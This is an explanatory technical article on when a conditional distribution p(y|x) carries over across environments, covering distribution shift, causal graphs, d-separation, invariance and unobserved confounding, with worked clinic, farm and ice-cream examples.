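# When p(y|x) can be estimated from x alone: unobserved causes, spurious correlations and distribution shift

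## Conditional distributions, causal graphs and kinds of shift

A predictive model estimates how likely each value of an outcome y is, given recorded inputs x. The outcome might be whether a patient has a disease, and the inputs the patient's age, temperature and blood results. These probabilities form the conditional distribution of y given x, written p(y|x). People usually fit such a model on data from one place and period and then use it in another, where the joint distribution of x and y may differ. Any such difference is a distribution shift.

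It is partly true that a model can get p(y|x) right only if x contains every cause of y, but this common rule of thumb needs to be stated much more precisely.

### What p(y|x) is and how a model learns it

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with a cough. It records whether each has a fever (x) and later tests each for flu (y).

| | Flu | No flu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 150 | 100 | 250 |
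| No fever | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the fever row, 150 of the 250 patients have flu, so p(flu | fever) is 0.6. Without a fever, the probability is 50 out of 750, or about 0.07. Reading down the flu column gives a different quantity, p(x|y). Of the 200 patients with flu, 150 have a fever, so p(fever | flu) is 0.75. The estimate of 0.6 is correct for this clinic even though fever does not cause flu and the table contains none of the things that do, such as contact with an infected person.

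Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, illustrates this with an insurer setting a premium for a man who has a body mass index of 25 and drinks one glass of red wine a day. The insurer needs the heart attack rate among people who match him on those three facts, which may be difficult in practice because there may be few of them. The price doesn't depend on whether wine prevents heart attacks.

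With thousands of inputs nobody matches anybody, and a model has to fill the gaps. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks from some family of functions the one with the lowest average loss over the m training examples:

(1/m) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

This average is used in place of the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution p(x,y). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives two conditions under which this works. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the family of functions must not be so rich that it can fit any labels. If both conditions hold, the risk of the chosen function approaches the lowest risk in the family as data accumulate.

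The lowest-risk function depends on the loss. Under log loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened, it is p(y|x), provided the family contains it. Under squared error it is the average of y at each x, and under a count of mistakes it is only the more likely class. A model trained on the clinic's records with log loss would predict 0.6 and 0.07, the same probabilities that counting gives. The guarantee covers only new patients from the same distribution. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only while experimental conditions stay identical.

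"Estimating p(y|x) from x alone" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The first is predicting y with x as the only input, after training on data that contained both x and y, as the clinic's records do. The second is learning p(y|x) from data in which y was never recorded, such as fever readings with no flu tests, which is possible only under strong assumptions about how x and y are related. Most of what follows concerns the first meaning.

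### Environments and shifts

An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of x and y: a hospital, a region, a year. That joint distribution splits in two ways,

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y),

and the standard names for shifts go by which factor moves. The examples are from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to label cartoons of them.
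- **Label shift:** p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, and its symptoms are what they always were.
- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) itself changes. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States.

The clinic example shows how differently the first two kinds of shift can affect a model. Suppose an epidemic arrives and 600 of the next 1,000 patients have flu. Fever is as common within each group as before, so three quarters of the flu patients (450) have a fever, as do one in eight of the other 400 (50). p(flu | fever) is then 450 out of 500, or 0.9, and p(flu | no fever) is 150 out of 500, or 0.3. The old model still predicts 0.6 and 0.07. This is pure label shift, and it has changed p(y|x), as label shift nearly always does.

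Suppose instead that there is no epidemic, but a new receptionist admits feverish people more readily, based on fever alone, until half the patients have a fever. Of the feverish patients, 60% still have flu. This is covariate shift, and the old model remains correct. In both cases half the patients arrive with a fever, so the clinic could not use the fever readings to determine which case it was in.

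Pooling data from several environments does not correct the estimate. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes ERM across several environments as combining all their data and minimising the average loss. If the clinic's ordinary and epidemic patients are combined, the fever row holds 750 people, 600 of them with flu, so the pooled estimate is 0.8, which is wrong in both periods.

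Usage varies. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves "concept drift" for a change in p(y|x) with p(x) held fixed, which would exclude the epidemic. The broader definition above includes it, so one event can be both a label shift and a concept shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" or "target shift" for label shift. Tasche also notes a standing criticism that assuming covariate shift or label shift alone is not enough for common adaptation tasks. Real environments often differ in several factors together.

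### Causal graphs and interventions

Whether p(y|x) stays the same when the environment changes depends on which variables cause which. A table of counts does not contain this information, but a causal graph does. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. A variable's direct causes are its causal parents, and every variable reached from it by following the arrows is its descendant.

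Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are included. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, gives the example of striking a match, which directly causes the flame if the heat of the sulphur tip is not a variable. If it is added, the strike causes the heat and the heat causes the flame.

Behind each node stands a mechanism, the rule that produces the variable from its parents and some noise. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, write it as an assignment:

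variable := f(parents, noise)

The symbol := indicates that the rule runs in one direction only. The noise includes both real chance and every unrecorded influence on the variable. Written as a probability, a mechanism is p(variable | parents), and when the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms. For the clinic, the graph is flu → fever and the product is p(flu) p(fever | flu). The epidemic changed p(flu) but not p(fever | flu).

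An intervention, written do(x), replaces the mechanism for x with a value that someone imposes. In the graph this deletes every arrow into x and leaves the rest standing. The resulting distribution of the outcome, p(y | do(x)), can differ from p(y|x), and Spirtes's wine drinkers show why. Suppose that socio-economic status z leads people both to drink moderate amounts of red wine and to live healthily, while the wine itself does nothing. Then z is a confounder, a variable that causes both an input and the outcome, and the two quantities are

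p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(z) p(y|x,z)

with both sums running over the values of z. They differ only in the weights. Seeing that a man drinks a glass a day is evidence about his status, so the first formula uses p(z|x). Paying the whole population to drink a glass a day is evidence about nobody's status, so the second uses p(z). The insurer, who only observes, should use the first. A health agency planning the payments needs the second, and if it used the first it would expect a fall in heart attacks that never came.

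Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the same gap with two genes whose activity is equally correlated with a trait. One gene causes the trait, and the other only shares a cause with it. Both genes predict the trait well as long as nobody intervenes, but only knocking out the first changes the trait.

### When conditioning blocks a path

A path is a sequence of distinct nodes joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Two variables can be dependent only if an open path connects them. Conditioning on a variable means considering only cases where it has a known value, as a model does with each of its inputs. Whether conditioning opens or blocks a path depends on which of three shapes the path has at that variable.

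| Shape | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, a → m → b | exposure to chickenpox → infection → rash | open | blocked |
| Fork, a ← m → b | tidal range ← phase of the moon → brightness of the night | open | blocked |
| Collider, a → m ← b | battery charged → bulb lit ← switch on | blocked | open |

The chain and the fork are intuitive. In the chain, once a child is infected, where she caught the virus doesn't affect whether she gets the rash. In the fork, among nights with the same phase of the moon, brighter nights don't tend to have bigger tides.

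Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two causes, can make each cause informative about the other even if they are otherwise independent. For example, a battery's charge may be independent of a switch's position, but if the switch is on and the bulb is dark, the battery must be flat, supposing that nothing else can fail. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, such as a neighbour's remark that the house looked dark, also opens the path, though usually more weakly.

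For longer paths the rule is the one Judea Pearl introduced under the name d-separation. A set of variables S blocks a path if either of two things is true somewhere along it:

1. The path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S.
2. The path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

If S blocks every path between a and b, then a and b are independent given S. If any path stays open, they are dependent unless separate influences happen to cancel exactly. Adding inputs is therefore not always safer, because a new input may be a collider that makes x dependent on an unrecorded variable it was previously independent of.

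### Spurious correlation and causal sufficiency

An input can be connected to y by an open path without causing y. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a third variable, so the link between tides and bright nights is spurious because both depend on the moon. But Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this link is also stable, and that one could predict tides from bright nights reasonably well.

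Machine-learning researchers seldom define "spurious correlation" causally. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers on spurious correlations, allowing each paper to fall under more than one category. In 126 papers (44%), a correlation was considered spurious because it does not generalise to new data, while 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the pasture or desert behind them.

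For the question of when p(y|x) carries over, a useful definition of a spurious correlation has two conditions. The statistical link between an input and y must not be due to the input causing y, and it must be able to change or vanish across environments. The tides example fails the second condition because its link is stable across environments on Earth. The pasture example meets both conditions, as does fever at the clinic, since fever does not cause flu and the epidemic raised p(flu | fever) from 0.6 to 0.9. Spurious correlations can still be very useful in environments where they hold.

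The definition is meaningful only if the environments are specified, because any correlation would break under some conceivable distribution. Bell and Wang find that authors rarely specify the environments. Calling a relationship invariant also requires specifying them, because it means that the relationship is the same in every environment under consideration.

Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population when every common cause of two or more of them is either in the set or has the same value for every member of the population. This condition covers only common causes, so a causally sufficient set can still lack other important variables.

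Suppose a farmer assigns fertiliser to plots by lottery and records only the dose and the yield. Unrecorded hail also affects the yield, but dose and yield are a causally sufficient pair because hail has no influence on the dose. If the farmer instead gives more fertiliser to poorer soil, soil quality becomes a common cause, and the recorded variables are no longer causally sufficient unless they include it. Hail can be part of the noise term for yield alone, whereas unrecorded soil quality would be part of the noise terms for both variables and make those terms dependent. Recording every cause of y is a much stronger requirement than causal sufficiency, since it would include hail, pests, the batch of seed and anything else that affects the yield.

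Because of the clause about constant values, sufficiency depends on the population. If all the plots on a farm have the same soil, leaving soil out does no harm there. It may do harm across the county, where soils differ and farmers adjust their doses to suit, so variables that are causally sufficient in the training data can be insufficient where the model is used next. Even when the variables are sufficient in both places, p(y|x) can differ between them. In a district with twice the hail, where farmers also assign doses by lottery, dose and yield are as causally sufficient as on the lottery farm, but the expected yield at each dose is lower.

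## The condition under which p(y|x) carries over to new data

Doubling the hail changes p(yield | dose), but a receptionist who admits more feverish patients does not change p(flu | fever). Adding the environment to the causal graph as a variable helps us see, in general, which differences between environments change p(y | x).

### The environment as a node in the graph

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, describe the construction. Take the causal graph and add a node E whose value is the name of the environment, such as "district A" or "district B". E has no parents, and it has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. The records from district A are then simply the records with E = A, so the conditional distribution in environment e is

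p_e(y|x) = p(y | x, E = e)

The relationship p(y|x) is invariant exactly when it is the same for every environment e, which means that y is independent of E given x. If you already know the inputs for a case, learning which environment it came from then cannot improve your prediction of y.

This condition requires no causal assumptions, but a causal graph lets us check it using d-separation. p(y|x) is invariant if x blocks every path between E and y, and changes if a path stays open, unless the effects cancel exactly. In the district with more hail, knowing the dose does not block the path E → hail → yield. The receptionist influenced the mix of patients only through fever, so once the fever reading is known, who was at the desk makes no difference.

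### Three conditions that are enough

Checking every path requires the whole graph, which people rarely have. A simpler set of conditions also guarantees invariance:

1. x contains every causal parent of y.
2. The mechanism of y, including the distribution of its noise, is the same in every environment.
3. x contains no effects of y, direct or indirect.

To prove this, we write the mechanism as y := f(parents, n), where n is the noise, and assume as before that the noise terms of different variables are independent.

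- Because x contains no effects of y, nothing in x was computed from n. So n is independent of x in every environment.
- Because x contains all the parents, fixing x fixes the parents. The only part of f(parents, n) that still varies is n.
- p_e(y|x) is therefore the distribution of f(parents, n) with the parents held at their known values. Neither f nor the distribution of n depends on the environment, so p_e(y|x) doesn't either.

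Bühlmann (2018) states this result in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* for the case where x is exactly the set of parents of y, and calls the proof trivial.

The same conclusion follows from the graph. E cannot be a parent of y, because the mechanism of y does not change, so every path from E reaches y through one of y's parents or one of its effects. In the first case, the parent is in x and is not a collider, because its arrow points to y, so it blocks the path. In the second case, the path has an arrow leaving E at one end and an arrow leaving y at the other, so two arrows must meet head to head somewhere along it. The first such collider, counting from y, is an effect of y. Neither it nor any of its descendants is in x, so the collider blocks the path.

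*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) distinguishes the "fixed relationship assumption", that p(y|x) stays the same, from the "fixed mechanism assumption", that the rule producing y stays the same. A fixed mechanism gives a fixed relationship only if x contains the right variables.

Nothing guarantees that a mechanism will stay fixed, either. A new variety of wheat may respond differently to fertiliser. Thams (2022) calls the stability of causal relationships "only an assumption", though an appealing one, in *Causality and Distribution Shift*. For example, a drug may have roughly the same effect in two health systems even though their doctors give it to quite different patients.

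The idea predates machine learning. Economists in the 1930s and 1940s wanted equations that would survive a change of policy, and they called an equation autonomous if it would still hold when other parts of the economy changed. Bühlmann traces the step from causes to invariance to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) lists Haavelmo's autonomy as one of two attributes that distinguish structural equations from ordinary algebra. Each equation represents a separate process, so one can change while the rest stay the same. The other attribute is that structural equations run in only one direction. The reverse step, from observed invariance to causes, is the basis of invariant causal prediction, a method introduced in 2016.

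### When an effect of y can stay in x

The ban on effects is stricter than it needs to be, and it can be costly, because effects are often good predictors. Suppose an agency estimates wheat yields partly by counting the lorry loads that leave each farm. The number of loads depends on the yield and on the size of the lorries. Write c for the causes of yield: dose, soil and hail. By Bayes' rule,

p_e(yield | c, loads, size) ∝ p(yield | c) p(loads | yield, size)

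Both factors on the right are mechanisms. If neither changes, the left-hand side doesn't change either, even though loads are an effect of yield. So an effect can stay in x if its mechanism is the same in every environment and x also contains its other causes, or at least those that differ between environments.

Now suppose farms in one district buy bigger lorries and the agency doesn't record lorry size. The same yield then takes fewer loads, so a model trained elsewhere will predict too little wheat. In the graph, loads are a collider on the path E → size → loads ← yield, and the agency opens this path by conditioning on loads. Adding lorry size to the inputs blocks it again.

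Rojas-Carulla and colleagues similarly conclude that the smallest set of inputs that is invariant and predicts best contains all the parents of y, and that any effects of y in the set are direct.

The three conditions are not necessary even after this relaxation. The clinic's p(flu | fever) was still correct under the new receptionist, even though its only input, fever, was an effect of flu.

### Does x have to contain every cause?

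Now let x consist of some of the causes of y, and let u stand for the causes that nobody recorded. In any environment,

p_e(y|x) = ∫ p_e(y, u | x) du

= ∫ p_e(y | x, u) p_e(u|x) du

= ∫ p(y | x, u) p_e(u|x) du

The first two lines follow from the rules of probability. The last line drops the subscript e from the first factor. This is valid as long as the mechanism of y is fixed, because x and u together contain every cause of y and none of its effects, so the pair meets the three conditions. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives the same formula.

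The learned relationship is an average over the possible values of u, with weights p_e(u|x). Only these weights can differ between environments. If they stay the same, so does p(y|x), and it carries over to new data even though u is unobserved.

This can happen in two ways. Hail acts as ordinary noise if it is unrelated to the dose and equally common everywhere. Soil quality is related to the dose, because farmers put more fertiliser on poor soil, but it is also harmless if the mix of soils and the farmers' habits are the same everywhere. A field that gets a heavy dose is then equally likely to have poor soil in every district. A model of p(yield | dose) will still give correct forecasts for fields that farmers have dosed in the usual way, although it would be a bad guide to how much fertiliser to apply.

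So the claim that a model can learn p(y|x) correctly "only if all causes are observed" is false as it stands.

The weights can change for two reasons, which Bayes' rule makes visible:

p_e(u|x) = p_e(x|u) p_e(u) / p_e(x)

p(y|x) may change because the distribution of u changes, as when a district has poorer soil, or because the way x depends on u changes. If farmers stop looking at the soil and assign doses by lottery, a heavy dose is no longer a sign of poor soil. p(yield | dose) is then different, even though the soils are the same and wheat responds to soil and dose as it did before. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that an intervention on x leaves p(y|x,u) unchanged but may change p(y|x).

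A change in the weights does not always change the average of y at a given x. If u simply adds to y, that average depends on u only through the average of u at that x. If hail losses in a new environment are more variable but the same on average, the change would make a forecast of the full distribution of yields inaccurate without biasing a forecast of the mean.

### Why causal sufficiency is not enough

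Requiring only causal sufficiency prevents the problem with soil, but p(y|x) can still change when there is a change in a cause that affects only y, as in the district with twice the hail.

A simplified version of a model from Zuo and Wang makes this exact. Let

y := c₁ + c₂ + n

where c₁, c₂ and n are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Only c₂ and y are recorded. The unobserved cause c₁ has no influence on c₂, so there is no confounder and the recorded pair is causally sufficient. Given c₂, the outcome is normal with mean c₂ and variance 2. If a new environment raises the mean of c₁ by δ, the outcome given c₂ has mean c₂ + δ, and the old model is wrong by δ at every input.

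No amount of training data from the old environment would help. The regression coefficient on c₂ is still 1, the true causal effect, so a study could estimate that effect perfectly and still predict y badly in another environment.

In *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) state that causal solutions are invariant only if the recorded data include every driver of the outcome that may change where the model is used. The data can omit drivers that stay the same.

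Recording every cause is necessary only if the environments can differ without limit. Suppose that y depends on u even when x is known, so that at some x two values u₁ and u₂ lead to different distributions of y. If cases with this x always have u = u₁ in one environment and u = u₂ in another, then by the integral formula p_e(y|x) equals p(y|x,u₁) in the first and p(y|x,u₂) in the second, so it is not invariant. An input set that leaves such a u undetermined therefore fails under some conceivable shift in u. But a forecaster needs protection only against shifts that could plausibly occur, and for many unobserved causes there are far fewer of these.

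The table lists the farm cases. "Carries over" means the distribution of yield given the recorded inputs is the same in the old and new districts.

| What differs in the new district | Recorded inputs | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers use more fertiliser | dose, soil, hail | Yes | All causes are recorded and the mechanism is unchanged |
| Wheat variety responds differently to fertiliser | dose, soil, hail | No | The mechanism of yield has changed |
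| Farmers use more fertiliser; hail is as common as before | dose, soil | Yes | Hail given the inputs is unchanged |
| Hail is twice as common | dose, soil | No | Hail given the inputs has changed, with no confounder missing |
| Rainfall is higher, but it has no effect on yield, hail, soil or dose | dose, hail | Yes | Soil given the inputs is unchanged |
| Farmers assign doses by lottery | dose, hail | No | A heavy dose is no longer a sign of poor soil |
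| Lorries are bigger | dose, soil, hail, loads, lorry size | Yes | The mechanism of loads is unchanged and its other cause is recorded |
| Lorries are bigger | dose, soil, hail, loads | No | Conditioning on loads opens a path through lorry size |

### The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors

If the three conditions hold for the causal parents, a model that uses only those parents will be correct in every environment. Other inputs might add information, so this model isn't necessarily the best, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that it is the best in one particular sense.

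Let S be a set of inputs for which p(y|x_S) is invariant, where x_S means the inputs in S. The causal parents are the main example. Consider the predictor that ignores all other inputs and returns the average of y given x_S:

f_S(x) = E[y | x_S]

The theorem shows that no continuous function of the inputs has a lower worst-case expected squared error than f_S over all distributions in which y has the same relationship to x_S as it had in training. The distribution of the inputs may change in any way, and so may the relationship between y and the inputs outside S.

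For any distribution Q in the class, the proof constructs another distribution P that keeps the joint distribution of x_S and y but makes the remaining inputs independent of both. P is also in the class, since y has the same relationship to x_S. Under P the remaining inputs carry no information about y, so no predictor has lower error than f_S. And f_S has the same error under P as under Q, because it ignores the inputs that changed. Therefore no predictor has a lower worst-case error over the class than f_S.

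The guarantee requires the relationship between y and x_S to be the same in all the training environments and in the new one. One can test this across the training environments, but testing it in the new environment requires outcomes from there. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no non-trivial statement about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of this kind. The guarantee also assumes squared-error loss and a technical condition on the densities of the distributions. The linear version further requires y to be a linear function of x_S plus noise that is independent of x_S and has the same distribution in every environment.

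Christiansen and colleagues extend the guarantee to cases with an unobserved confounder, in which even p(y|x) for the causal parents can change. They write the outcome as y := f(x) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and may be related to x through the confounder. The causal function f gives the average outcome when someone sets x by intervention, so here it differs from the ordinary average of y given x. The expected squared error of f is the variance of ξ, however x changes. If at least one possible environment breaks the link between x and the confounder, as the dosing lottery does, then ξ is unrelated to x in that environment and no predictor can have an expected squared error below the variance of ξ. No predictor therefore has a lower worst-case error than f. In the training environment, however, the ordinary average of y given x is at least as accurate as f and usually more so.

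Neither result covers shifts in the unobserved causes. Christiansen and colleagues allow interventions on x and on outside variables that influence x, but not on the confounder or the noise of y, so their theorem does not cover a district with twice as much hail.

### Why the guarantee says little about mild shifts

The worst case is over a very large class of environments, including ones where every non-causal input has become noise or has reversed its relationship to y. If the actual shifts are small, the predictor with the best worst-case performance can do clearly worse than others in practice.

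A small version of a model that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse shows how large the difference can be. Let y := x + n and z := a·y + m, with x, n and m independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Here x is a cause of y and z is an effect, and the number a varies between environments. The causal predictor is just x, and its expected squared error is 1 for every a. Suppose that a = 1 in training. The best predictor from both inputs is then (x + z)/2. Its expected squared error in a new environment is

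(1 − a)²/4 + (1 − a/2)² + 1/4

| Value of a in the new environment | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error using x only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error using x and z | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Using z halves the error when there is no shift. It still reduces the error for any a between about 0.38 and 2.62, including a = 0.5, where the link between y and z is half as strong. The proof constructs an environment with a = 0, where z is pure noise. As the theorem states, the causal predictor has the better worst case, because the error of the predictor that uses z grows without limit as a moves away from 1. But for someone who expects a to stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst case is a poor reason to discard z, since z reduces the error throughout that range.

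Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors in their version of the model. If *a* varies around zero, training on the pooled data gives a higher average error than using the invariant inputs alone. If *a* varies around some other value, pooling is certain to do worse only when the variation is large enough. On a dataset about schools, their method performed about the same as pooling, which they think may be because the tasks were too similar.

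Other predictors are optimal when the shifts have a known maximum strength. Bühlmann describes anchor regression, one such method for linear models with a recorded variable that causes the differences between environments. A tuning parameter sets how strong a shift the model should withstand. At one setting the method is ordinary least squares, and as the parameter grows it approaches a standard method for estimating causal effects. However, Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor designed for a limited set of shifts can do worse than the causal function if the real shifts go beyond that set.

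### What can still go wrong when p(y|x) is invariant

Even if p(y|x) is the same in every environment, a model can fail because it has only an estimate of p(y|x), and the quality of that estimate depends on which inputs were in the training data.

The clearest case is an input that never occurred in training. If no farmer in the old district used more than one unit of fertiliser, we can't predict from the records what two units would do without assuming something about the shape of the relationship. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the problem has no solution if the relationship could be any continuous function. For any predictor, some possible world matches the training distribution exactly, but the predictor's worst-case error there exceeds the best achievable by as much as one likes. This holds even if the training data determine the causal function exactly on the inputs they cover.

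Assumptions about the shape of the relationship can make prediction possible at inputs outside the training data. If the relationship is a straight line, its values on the training inputs determine it everywhere. A weaker assumption is that its slope is never steeper than some number K. If δ is the largest distance from a new input to the nearest training input, two such functions that agree on all the training inputs can differ by at most 2Kδ at a new one. In the simplest case, where every new environment breaks any link between x and unobserved causes, this difference adds at most 4K²δ² to the expected squared error. For example, if yield can change by up to 3 tonnes per unit of fertiliser, the added error is at most 0.36 when δ is 0.1 units and at most 36 when δ is 1 unit.

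A model can also be too simple for the true relationship. Suppose that fields yield 2 tonnes on average without fertiliser, 5 tonnes with one unit and 4 tonnes with two, because too much fertiliser harms the crop. In the old district, 99 plots get none, 99 get one unit and 2 get two. A straight line fitted to these plots predicts about 7.6 tonnes at two units instead of 4. This hardly affects the average error in the old district, where only one plot in a hundred gets two units, but it greatly increases the average error in a district where half the plots do, even though p(yield | dose) is the same in both. A line fitted in a district that used only one or two units would slope downwards.

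A more flexible model could estimate the yield at each dose separately, but its estimate for two units would come from only two plots. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* lists three situations in which covariate shift causes trouble: the model cannot represent the true relationship, the training data are limited, or the training data miss parts of the new distribution. Even a model large enough to fit every training example can do badly on rare groups, and the paper cites an experiment in which such a model's results improved when training concentrated on the group it did worst on.

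Finally, a correct model can make more errors because the new cases are harder to classify. Suppose the clinic diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. In its original records, this rule is wrong for 150 of 1,000 patients, or 15%. After the receptionist raises the share of feverish patients to a half, it is wrong for about 23%, because it is wrong for 40% of patients with a fever but only 7% of those without. The model's probabilities are as accurate as before, so we can't conclude from a higher error rate alone that p(y|x) has changed.

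## How an unobserved cause changes p(y|x)

A learned p(y|x) is an average of p(y|x,u) over the values of any unobserved cause u, weighted by p(u|x). A small example shows how much this average can change when only p(u|x) changes.

### Sun, shorts and ice cream

On any day, a person may wear shorts (x = 1) and may buy an ice cream (y = 1). Sunshine (u = 1) makes both more likely, but wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream.

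| | Sunny | Not sunny |
|---|---|---|
| p(shorts given u) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| p(ice cream given u) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The model's data include shorts and ice cream but not the weather. It is sunny on half the days in a southern town and on a tenth of the days in a northern one. The expected counts for 1,000 days in each town are as follows.

| | South: days | South: with ice cream | North: days | North: with ice cream |
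|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, shorts | 500 × 0.8 = 400 | 400 × 0.6 = 240 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 80 × 0.6 = 48 |
| Not sunny, shorts | 500 × 0.1 = 50 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |
| Sunny, no shorts | 500 × 0.2 = 100 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |
| Not sunny, no shorts | 500 × 0.9 = 450 | 450 × 0.1 = 45 | 900 × 0.9 = 810 | 810 × 0.1 = 81 |

Adding the rows for shorts and the rows for no shorts gives the probabilities that a model would learn in each town:

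- South: p(y=1|x=1) = 245/450 = 0.544 and p(y=1|x=0) = 105/550 = 0.191
- North: p(y=1|x=1) = 57/170 = 0.335 and p(y=1|x=0) = 93/830 = 0.112

The difference comes from the weights. In the south, 400 of the 450 days with shorts are sunny, so p(sun | shorts) is 0.889, and 0.889 × 0.6 + 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.544. In the north, p(sun | shorts) is only 80/170, or 0.471, and the same calculation gives 0.335. The southern model would predict ice-cream sales on about 251 days in 1,000 in the north, but people there buy ice cream on 150.

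People in both towns respond to the weather in the same way, but p(shorts) falls from 0.45 in the south to 0.17 in the north, p(ice cream) from 0.35 to 0.15, and p(shorts | ice cream) from 0.70 to 0.38. The move north is therefore neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, and a correction designed for either would fail. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou et al., 2022) makes this point about any hidden subgroup that confounds all the recorded data. Only p(x,y|u) stays fixed, and nobody can estimate it directly without a record of u.

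Reddy and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight public datasets on subjects such as hospital readmission and food stamps. They found that p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) all differed between environments in every dataset, and take this as a sign of hidden confounding. This is weak evidence because a change in how y depends on its causes can have the same effect. For example, American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so a household may qualify in one state while an identical household in another does not.

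In the two towns, the smaller number of people in shorts is at least a hint that something has changed. There is no such hint when the hidden cause is independent of x, as with hail on the lottery farm. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) notes that p(y|x) then changes while p(x) stays the same.

### When the correlation vanishes

The link between shorts and ice cream disappears if the weather doesn't vary. In a town where every day is sunny, p(ice cream) is 0.6 with or without shorts, and in a town that is never sunny it is 0.1 either way. Shorts predict ice cream only because they are evidence about the weather, and in these towns the weather is already known.

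It also disappears if someone sets x by intervention. Suppose that in the southern town a coin toss decides each morning who wears shorts. Half of the days with shorts are then sunny, and so are half of the days without, so

p(y=1 | do(x=1)) = p(y=1 | do(x=0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The figure of 0.35 is specific to the south. The same coin toss in the north gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) call this kind of change in p(u) "confounder drift" and show that if every other mechanism is fixed, p(y|x) and p(y | do(x)) can change but p(y | do(x), u) cannot.

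Smaller changes in how people choose x weaken the correlation without removing it. Suppose shorts come into fashion in the south, and people wear them on 40% of cloudy days instead of 10%, while the climate and everyone's taste for ice cream stay the same. The share of shorts days that are sunny falls from 0.889 to 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. As a result, p(y=1|x=1) falls from 0.544 to 0.433, and p(y=1|x=0) rises from 0.191 to 0.225.

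When x and y share a hidden cause, comparing p(y|x) before and after a change may not show which mechanism changed. A different p(y|x) could mean that only the mechanism of x changed, or that the mechanisms of both x and y did. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in root cause analysis, where engineers try to work out which part of a system has failed.

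Sometimes the data can still rule out the first explanation. If only the way people choose x has changed, and x and y each take two values, then for every value of x

p_before(x, y=1) + p_after(x, y=0) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the two values of y exchanged. To see why, take x to be shorts and sort all days into those on which a person in shorts would buy ice cream and those on which the same person would not. The first term cannot exceed the share of the first group, nor the second term the share of the second group, and the two shares add up to 1. The new fashion passes easily, with 0.245 + 0.34 = 0.585. If the sum came to more than 1, the taste for ice cream must have changed too, provided that the climate had not. A sum below 1 leaves both explanations open.

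### How a correlation can change sign

An unobserved cause can also make a helpful input look harmful. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover. To put numbers on such a case, let u be the severity of an illness, x the dose of a drug and y a recovery score, each measured from its average:

x := u + n

y := x − 3u

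The noise n is normal with variance 1. Each unit of the drug raises the score by 1, each unit of severity lowers it by 3, and doctors give sicker patients more of the drug. Suppose that all patients at a given hospital have the same severity, which nobody records, and that severity is normally distributed across hospitals with variance 4.

Within any one hospital, −3u is a constant, so a graph of y against x is a line with slope +1. Now pool the hospitals:

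var(x) = 4 + 1 = 5

cov(x,y) = var(x) − 3 cov(x,u) = 5 − 3 × 4 = −7

slope = −7/5 = −1.4

In the pooled data, the drug appears to do harm. A hospital with severity u has an average dose of u and an average score of −2u, so the hospital averages lie on a line with slope −2. The pooled slope is an average of this slope and the slope of +1 inside each hospital, weighted by the variance of dose between and within hospitals, which gives (4 × (−2) + 1 × 1)/5 = −1.4. Since all the variables here are normal, −1.4x is the exact average of y at each dose in the pooled data, so a more flexible model would learn the same line.

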